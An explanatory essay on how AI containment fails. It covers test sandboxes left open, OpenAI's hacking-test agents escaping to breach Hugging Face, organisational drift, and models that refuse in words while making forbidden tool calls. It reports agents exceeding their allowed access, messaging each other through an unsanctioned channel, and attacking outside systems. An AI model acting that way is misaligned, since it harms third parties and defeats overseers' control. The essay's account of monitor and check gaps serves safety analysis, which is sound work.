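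At Irregular the records existed, but the break-ins were hard to find in them. The tests consist of attacks, so ordinary security monitors flag most of what a model legitimately does. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. If it had reviewed a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Casar asked whether anyone had collected the network logs of these environments, and who was responsible for reading them. A log of outgoing connections would have been much easier to search than the transcripts, because any connection from a supposedly sealed network to an outside address is a sign of trouble.

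Routine checks did not find the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic found three because another company had disclosed a breach, and its fourth because it was preparing files for METR. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular. There are probably more. Anthropic says that discovering the filter gap made it think it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was not surprised by the disclosures in Anthropic's report and would have expected "some set of mistakes at least as bad".

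### Error rates in other fields

In *Understanding BGP Misconfiguration* (2002), Ratul Mahajan, David Wetherall and Tom Anderson measured how often network operators get settings wrong. For three weeks, they monitored the announcements that networks exchange about which internet addresses they can reach. Mistakes affected between 0.2% and 1% of all routes in use each day, but only a small minority of the mistakes interrupted anyone's connection. Operators have little reason to look for harmless mistakes because nobody complains about them.

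Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's handbook on human reliability, published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983, estimates that people skip a given step in a long written procedure about 1 time in 100. If the procedure has boxes to tick, they skip it about 3 times in 1,000. A second person checking routine work misses about one error in ten. These estimates rest largely on expert judgement, and the true values could easily be several times higher or lower.

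Suppose an engineer has to get 20 settings right in a test environment and has a 0.3% chance of getting each one wrong. About 6% of environments will then contain at least one error. If a colleague catches nine in ten of these errors, that falls to about 0.6%, so a company with 1,000 environments would still have about six with an undetected error. Most of these errors would not open the boundary. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the colleague checks independently. Anthropic and Irregular shared the same false belief, and a second check based on the same belief adds very little protection.

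The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming argued that developers should assume human error as a baseline, and figures like these support that argument. A company with many environments should plan as if a few are misconfigured at any given time, even though it cannot tell which ones.

### Which checks would have caught the mistakes

The obvious remedies are a written checklist for the people who set up an environment and an automatic test that must pass before each run, but they would not have worked equally well.

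| Mistake | Written checklist | Automatic test before each run |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection open at Irregular | Doubtful | Yes, if it covered every machine the model could use |
| Fictional name matched a real website | No, Irregular checked and missed it | Probably |
| Filters off on contractor platforms | Unlikely | Yes, if somebody had included those platforms |
| GitHub reachable in the Kimi K3 test | Doubtful | Only if it tried GitHub |

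A checklist often records what people believe. An engineer who thinks the internet is off will tick "internet access disabled", and at Irregular that would have been wrong. Asking the engineer to try opening an outside website from the test machine would have worked much better, but a computer can do that more reliably and repeat it before every run.

Even an automatic test can miss an open connection if it runs on the wrong machine or tries the wrong addresses. The open connection belonged to the machines that Claude operated during the exercise, so a test on another computer might have found nothing. If Frontier's account is correct, its sandbox blocked most of the internet, so a test that tried a few random websites would have found them all blocked. It would be safer to compare the network's actual settings with a short list of permitted connections, and to refuse to start the exercise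 if they differ at all.

The test also has to be recent, because somebody could register the fictional company's name as a web address the day after an engineer checked it. Irregular now wants to check names again before each run for this reason. Engineers could avoid the problem altogether by using web addresses that internet standards reserve for examples, which nobody can register. But a model might recognise such an address and infer that the target was fake.

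For the filters, an automatic test would send a forbidden request through every route to the model and confirm that something blocks it. This test would have found the gap on the first day, but only if the list of routes had included the contractor platforms, which Anthropic had overlooked in its own risk assessment. A cruder check would have worked without such a list. The number of exchanges that the models process should equal the number that the filters examine plus any deliberate exemptions, and a difference of 133 million is easy to notice.

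Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, it also wants them to let the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that the task can be solved. An unsolvable task is a risk because an agent that cannot reach its intended target often looks for another one, as happened in two of the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic has also changed what it tells its models, and recommends the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

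These checks can fail too. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed the January incident. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but that one of the monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation. A simple connection test doesn't rely on the model's reasoning and takes only seconds, so even a 48-hour deadline leaves time for it. But the test won't help if staff can go ahead despite a failed result. When Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms and left the environments in use.

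## Whether organisations under pressure keep the boundary in force

A check helps only if people act on the result. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and each time the company either let the work continue or soon restarted it.

### From the first sighting to the breach

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a channel that nobody had set up for that purpose. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. Similar activity continued through June.

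On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They found that agents were using a shared internal service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, but the company discovered this only after the agents' heavy use made the service fail on 4 July.

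This time staff intervened, taking the service offline and cancelling the agents' credentials on 5 July. By the end of 6 July they had closed the routes they knew about and reported the underlying flaw to the software's maker. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised Hugging Face.

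OpenAI did not know this had happened. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had touched its data. On 19 July another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, led staff to stop ExploitGym. While investigating the alert on 20 July, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these after its own investigation, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the intruders. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

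Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had ended, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials for live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Much of this took less than 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, but agents had also read 956 secrets in its internal systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alarm. Booth considers the immediate consequences limited, but points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

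The consequences for OpenAI are still growing. It has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' actions, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026). Fifteen American states told it to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

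### What went wrong inside the company

Different people at OpenAI knew about different parts of the incident. One team saw the unauthorised internet access in May, and the on-call responders learned about the message board in June. But when staff were repairing the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

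It also seems to have been unclear who could stop the work. OpenAI is now setting out which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Companies usually write such rules when the answers were not clear enough before. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause a test unless they can quickly rule out a real problem. Together, the rules and this expectation would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June.

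Staff already had the alert on that occasion, so faster detection would have helped less than in July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

The restart looked safer than it was because OpenAI had misdiagnosed the incident. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. Repairing the software did not address the agents' habit of looking for ways out. OpenAI later found that its own training had sometimes rewarded this habit.

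OpenAI had also traded some restriction for usefulness. Some research tasks needed software packages or web pages, so it allowed limited connections and set the limits based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It monitored models' written reasoning mainly in agents that helped staff write code, more than in research and testing. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, quotes Booth as saying that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. The company was therefore watching some of its least understood models less closely than its established ones.

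The decision on 27 June is easier to understand without hindsight. The test consisted of hacking, so an alert about hacking was unsurprising. Even so, suppose that stopping a test costs $100,000 in lost work and a breach costs $50 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above one in 500, so staff should often stop for alerts that will almost certainly prove harmless. This is hard in practice because colleagues notice a stopped test immediately and may complain, while the person on call gets no credit for preventing a breach.

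### Evidence that speed came first

There is evidence of a general preference for speed at OpenAI, though the published record does not contain a decision to keep this particular test running for that reason. Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This account comes from *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a *New York Times* report whose reporters had seen messages from the employees. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. A spokesman said the company takes all such concerns seriously.

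This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture because it describes a specific warning and a reply that cited a release date. But the report does not connect the emails to the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI did not intend to release the research prototype that did most of the hacking, so a launch date is unlikely to have depended directly on it. The *Times* is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its report acknowledges.

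Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes similar pressure. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The warnings were partly about foreign governments and other outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology. That is a different danger from agents getting out, but weak controls could contribute to both.

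David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's products, explained in an essay why he was leaving. According to Moskovsky Komsomolets, he thought the company rushed from one launch to the next and could not take the care that safety required. He considered the Hugging Face incident typical of the industry because people in it work so fast. Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough planning and backup that an inevitable human mistake does not cause a catastrophe. This is one former employee's judgement, but his job gave him a good view of how launches and safety work competed for time.

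The public knows what OpenAI's staff did, but mostly not why. An independent investigation might have established what the responders were thinking, but OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period excludes the sighting in May and the advice on 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

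### Normalisation of deviance

An organisation can drift into danger even if nobody chooses speed over safety. The best-known account of how this happens is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings meant to seal it failed in the cold.

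Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged these rings, and the design did not allow for such damage. Each time they found damage, they studied it, concluded that the rings still had a margin of safety, formally accepted the risk and flew again. The next case of damage then looked normal, because they compared it with previous flights instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice.

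Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to stay on schedule. Pressure to launch mattered because it had shaped what everyone regarded as a reasonable risk. She also described "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's division of work keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

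Small relaxations of a standard can add up without anyone noticing. Suppose a team accepts any problem that is at most 10% worse than the last one it accepted. After ten rounds, it may be accepting problems 2.6 times as bad as the first.

OpenAI's conduct partly fits this theory. Its agents were not supposed to reach the internet on their own, but staff saw them do it in May and no disaster followed. On 27 June responders investigated a second warning sign, linked it to a known test and let the test continue, much as NASA's engineers explained the damage and approved the next flight. OpenAI also describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as a long-standing industry problem. Staff may find it hard to recognise an unusual case if they see agents cheat every week.

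Normalisation fits the events of July less well. OpenAI's staff treated the compromise of the shared service as a security incident rather than as normal, shut the service down and repaired it. Their mistake was to restart the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. The NASA engineers Vaughan studied had examined the same problem repeatedly over several years. At OpenAI, the sequence lasted about six weeks, different people handled different warnings, and leaders did not know some of what their staff had seen. Structural secrecy therefore explains the July restart better than normalisation does.

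The responders' messages from 27 June would help distinguish these explanations. If the responders wrote that agents did this all the time, that would support normalisation. If they thought the decision belonged to another team, the main problem was ownership. If they mentioned a deadline, commercial pressure had affected the decision directly.

### How pressure acts through permissions, monitoring and review

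Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how ordinary work could weaken an AI company's safeguards. They applied three methods from systems-safety engineering to an imaginary company whose developers use an AI coding agent. They based the company's safeguards on public documents and did not observe anyone at work, so their results show how safeguards could weaken but not how often they do.

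In this model, one set of policies governs the developers, the agent, the review of its code and the monitoring of its activity. Pressure to be productive affects all four. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions because a project needs them. They remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent produces more and more code. Each choice may be sensible, but they all reduce the margin of safety.

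When pressure weakens several safeguards at once, the combined effect can be much larger than any single change. If pressure doubles the miss rate of each of three independent safeguards, all three miss the same dangerous action eight times as often.

Removing monitoring rules that rarely trigger is especially risky. A rule meant to catch something that happens once in ten years on average has about a 90% chance of catching nothing in its first year. A busy analyst will see no difference between that rule and a useless one.

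Review can weaken without any change in policy if staffing doesn't keep up with the agent's output. If a reviewer has 40 hours a week to check 100 changes, each change gets 24 minutes. If the agent's output grows to 400 changes and the company hires nobody, each gets 6 minutes. More time would solve only part of the problem, because the agent also writes an explanation of each change. Carlucci and colleagues expect that even careful reviewers who read the explanation will check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently.

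A company can also lose its safety margin suddenly if it gives staff a more capable model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt the new model immediately, but adjusting the monitors takes time.

A correct decision to stop an agent can come too late if approval is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used describe monitoring after an agent finishes a session, when a reviewer may already have accepted its code. The documents also name someone who can expand an agent's use before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. They mention the power to pause an agent without stating who holds it. Somebody inside a company may have these powers, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's plan to clarify who may pause work suggests that this gap was more than an omission from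 the documents.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity, and the time between an alert and an intervention. OpenAI, for example, took eight days to shut down the service after the alert of 27 June. An auditor who saw these figures regularly could notice a decline before it led to an accident. Companies could give the auditor the full figures in confidence and publish only summaries, so that attackers would not learn where the safeguards were weakest.

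These patterns assume that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evades its monitors would make matters worse.

### Late reports

When containment fails, outsiders need to know quickly, because the owner of a system cannot replace stolen credentials or check what an agent read until somebody reports the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but some other incidents were reported much later. DT Next lists US government websites among the targets that OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to breach. The Associated Press dated such incidents to the summer, but OpenAI disclosed them only in late September. The access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, was also reported late.

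An organisation may report an incident late because staff knew and waited, or because nobody had noticed. Only the first would be evidence that it puts its own interests ahead of those of the people affected. At OpenAI, poor detection explains at least part of the delay, because a review of past activity in September found unauthorised internet access that the company had missed. To judge any single case, including the Medicare one, outsiders need to know when the access happened, when staff first learned of it and when they told the owner.

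The law may not require early reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web notes that this duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and the model that did most of the hacking was never for sale. Delangue wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Those records would also reveal some of the decisions that OpenAI's report does not explain.

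### Promises to pause

It is uncertain whether competition led OpenAI to keep a test running, but competition openly influenced a change in Anthropic's safety policy. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

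Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would continue and set the pace of development. It also thought that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against theft by a powerful government. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

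Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most in a close race, which is when the new policy allows Anthropic to continue. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is and how dangerous its models are. If every leading company adopted the same condition, all of them could continue in a close race, even if each would have preferred to stop.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its pause would not change what its rivals do and if it is more careful than they are. The first assumption is uncertain, because a pause by a leading company might also persuade rivals or governments to act. Every company in a race is inclined to make the second assumption about itself. But the old promise may have been worth less than it seemed, and if Anthropic would have broken it under pressure, a weaker promise at least gives governments and customers a more accurate idea of what to expect.

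The change is clearer evidence of competitive pressure than anything in the record of the Hugging Face case, because Anthropic made it in writing and cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason. Both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work later in 2026, so the change does not mean that companies will never stop. But by then their security failures were public and regulators were asking questions. Either company would find it harder to stop over a warning that only its own staff had seen, in the week before a rival's launch.

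## What happens when systems are moved to settings they were not designed for

Containment can stop protecting people even if nobody breaks or neglects it. The owner of a system may openly move it to a new setting, for good reasons, and wrongly assume that it is as safe there as before. The new setting may lack a safeguard that the old one supplied, or it may present inputs that the system has never handled. The standard engineering examples are the Therac-25 radiation machine for a missing safeguard and the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket for unfamiliar inputs.

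### The Therac-25

In late 1982 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited began selling the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treats tumours with radiation. Hospitals installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

AECL reused some of the software from the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 in the Therac-25. On the earlier machines the computer was a convenience, and the hardware could work safely without it. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from turning on if the machine was set up wrongly. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for this protection and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards.

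The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times as strong, with a target and a filter in its path. Without them, the strong beam would give a patient an enormous dose. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays and did not register the correction, while another part moved the equipment into position for electrons. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to continue. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. In April the same error gave a second patient at the hospital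 an overdose, and he died three weeks later.

The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner report that a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about the Therac-25's software problem, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to the same bug. The bug was only a nuisance on his machine, because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

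The failed assumption was that software with a good record on the old machines would be safe without their hardware interlocks. Suppose the software sets up a dangerous beam once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlocks stop all but one in 1,000 of those. The old machine would then overdose one patient in 10 million, and its owners would consider the software reliable. Without the interlocks, the same software would overdose one patient in 10,000. The blown fuses in Chicago were evidence that the interlocks were hiding the software's faults, but nobody recognized this until the accidents.

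AECL was in the best position to know. Its engineers had chosen which protections to leave out, but its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL also had warnings. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant recommended a separate device to check the position of the turntable that held the equipment in the beam's path. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL had not installed it by the time of the Tyler accidents. (It might not have prevented them unless it also checked that the position matched the strength of the beam.)

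The hospitals had much less chance of knowing. AECL's staff told them that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no similar accidents. One operator testified that in training she had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible.

Hardware protection can also be less independent of software than it looks. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

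### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

Part of this software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that staff could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it to give both rockets the same software.

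The alignment function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence the number exceeded that limit. The computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

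The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For horizontal velocity, this was true only on Ariane 4. Suppose the value peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. On Ariane 5 it would be five times as high, or 50,000, which is far above the limit.

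Anyone who compared Ariane 5's planned trajectory with the limit in the code could have found the problem. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the system's specification, so the supplier was not required to test against it. The Board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the error. Engineers had planned to include the real units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. Outside reviewers had little chance of noticing the assumption because it was buried in extensive documentation.

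### When a learned goal stops matching the intended one

The limit on Ariane 5 was written in the code, where somebody could have found it, but nobody writes down the conditions under which a trained AI model will behave well. Its developers can only test it, and the tests may resemble its training more than its later use. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in training and in use.

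A system moved to a setting it was not designed for may fail to do anything sensible. It may also keep its skills but use them for the wrong purpose. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it happens when the system has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other settings.

The classic demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's score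 which one it had learned.

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for distinguishing a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how probable the agent's behaviour in the new setting would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it came from a program that pursues none. If the first probability is higher on average and the agent earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralised its goal. The test needs assumptions about which goals and programs are likely in the first place, so it is much easier to apply to a small game than to a large model.

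More varied training helped in CoinRun, where the agent went after the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But a similar agent, trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze, kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large area. Developers also have to know what to vary, and they can move the coin only if they have realised that its position might matter.

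Language models can fail in a similar way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model two personas, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse, though the questions were identical apart from their labels. The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on the A questions. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still have answered the B questions, but the training had selected the Alice persona, which refused them.

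In another version, the labels were years, and training on 2025 tasks improved performance on those tasks but left it poor on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. The researchers built these failures deliberately, so the results show that a system can perform well in training and fail elsewhere, but not how often this happens by accident. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to help make such failures predictable. According to the paper, comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes behaviour outside training.

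### Wider access

An AI system's setting most commonly changes when its operator gives it more access to make it more useful. A school might start with an assistant that drafts letters to parents, then let it read the grades database to fill in details, and later let it correct mistakes in the database. Each step saves work, but the school may have judged the assistant safe when a person still had to read its output and act on it, and the assistant can now change grades without that review.

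The model's trained refusals may also become less reliable. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first in an ordinary chat and then with tools that could, for example, change a grade or retrieve a patient's record. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, the share that led to a forbidden action once it had tools ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low share is weak evidence of safety, because it used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and the action was unsafe every time.

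Some of this gap may come from wording, because the versions with tools explicitly told the model to use them. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts identical and still found that violations rose from 0% in chat to as much as 85% with tools. The effect can be much smaller. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them. In these studies, tools made refusals less reliable, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the test. An operator therefore can't use a chat result to predict how reliably a model will refuse once it has tools.

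Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models this activity was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe actions. But restoring it to its level in chat prevented only some unsafe actions, mostly by making the model stop using tools altogether. Whether a model acts seems to depend only partly on whatever makes it refuse in words.

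A model can even refuse a request in its reply while carrying it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly with requests designed to get around their training. All six sometimes told the user they could not help while making the forbidden call. An operator who read only the replies would think the safeguard had worked. Adding software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal information, but the models attempted the calls just as often. An operator who later removed such a block to make an agent more useful would therefore be removing a safeguard that was still stopping forbidden calls.

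Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that can read customer records and an agent that can send emails may each be acceptable, but an agent that can do both can send the records to a stranger. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, and reviewing each permission separately misses these combinations. Raftari makes this argument about the OpenAI incident, in which no single capability explains the harm.

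An operator can withdraw a permission in minutes, which restores the old limits on future actions. Some past actions can also be reversed, such as a changed grade if somebody kept the original, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger. Withdrawing access also becomes harder over time if the organisation has reassigned the people who used to do the system's work.

### Prototypes without production safeguards

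Developers also run unfinished models internally without the safeguards they use for their products, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. These models lack the filters that block dangerous requests and any monitoring that covers only products. They may also have tools and network connections that no customer would get.

The product's safety record can then mislead people much as the Therac-20's did. If a million customers use a model without a serious incident, that is evidence about the model together with its filters and monitors, but much weaker evidence about the model alone. To judge the model alone, someone would have to count how often the filters stopped something, just as someone had to find out why the fuses in Chicago kept blowing.

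This change of setting is the easiest to reverse, because the developer still has the model and can turn the safeguards back on or shut it down. But the developer can't undo what a prototype has already done to other people's systems, and if no monitor was running, there are no monitoring records to consult.

### Published and stolen weights

When other people obtain a model's parameters, also called its weights, the developer loses nearly every form of oversight at once. It cannot filter requests, see what users are doing, close an abuser's account, install a correction or retire the model. Trained behaviour does go with the weights, but the new owner can retrain the model to remove it. (Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive this.)

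Oversight can continue after a model's weights are published. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can add its own filters and monitors, and may supervise the model more closely than the developer would have. But this depends on each new operator. Gupta and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B took a forbidden action on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat when the operator's standing instructions were neutral, but on only 3% when they included explicit safety reminders. The developer can recommend such reminders but can't make operators include them.

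If enough people have a model's weights, somebody will probably remove its safeguards. Suppose 10,000 people download the model and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of removing the safeguards and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is more than 99.99%, and anyone can then use that version.

Theft may result in fewer copies of a model's weights than publication, because the thief may keep them secret. But the developer has not chosen the timing or checked whether the model is safe to release, and may have been withholding it because it was dangerous. Publication also lets outside researchers study the model and defenders prepare for its misuse, whereas even the developer may not know that a theft has happened.

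Neither kind of loss can be reversed in practice. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but could not delete those people had already downloaded. A developer can still reduce the harm, for example by warning the people whose systems the model could attack. It can also keep later models to itself, so that the lost one gradually matters less.

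### When a change of setting can be safe

Engineers often move systems to new settings successfully. Ariane 5 went on to make more than a hundred flights before it retired in 2023. The Inquiry Board told engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the code, check the range of values each variable could take, and include the trajectory in specifications and tests. It did not tell them to stop reusing software. After a recall in 1987, AECL added hardware safeguards against software errors to the Therac-25.

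A staged rollout, in which the operator starts with a few users and expands only if nothing goes wrong, limits the damage from assumptions that nobody has identified. Suppose a new setting causes a failure once in 1,000 uses. A first stage of 3,000 uses would have about a 95% chance of revealing the problem and would cause about three failures. Going straight to a million uses would cause about 1,000. An operator can also expand an agent's permissions in stages. The school could let its assistant propose grade corrections for a month, with a teacher reviewing each one, and see how many the teacher rejects before letting the assistant make them alone.

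A developer can release a model's weights in stages, unless they are stolen first, but it can't reverse any stage. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, which gave it time to look for misuse before releasing the more capable versions. A developer can also offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. When it publishes them, though, it has to assess the model for settings it can't list, including those in which someone has removed the safeguards.

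A policy of reassessing systems needs a rule for when to do so. Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force programme in which the builders of space systems must give operators a report on the risks and operating limits, and update it if any design or operating parameter changes after approval in a way that affects safety. They consider the full programme impractical for commercial products, but suggest that governments could require manufacturers to give users similar information. They also cite a proposal for an independent panel to analyse each new type of radiation machine before hospitals use it. A comparable rule for AI agents could require a new assessment whenever somebody adds a tool, replaces the model, removes a filter or admits a new group of users.

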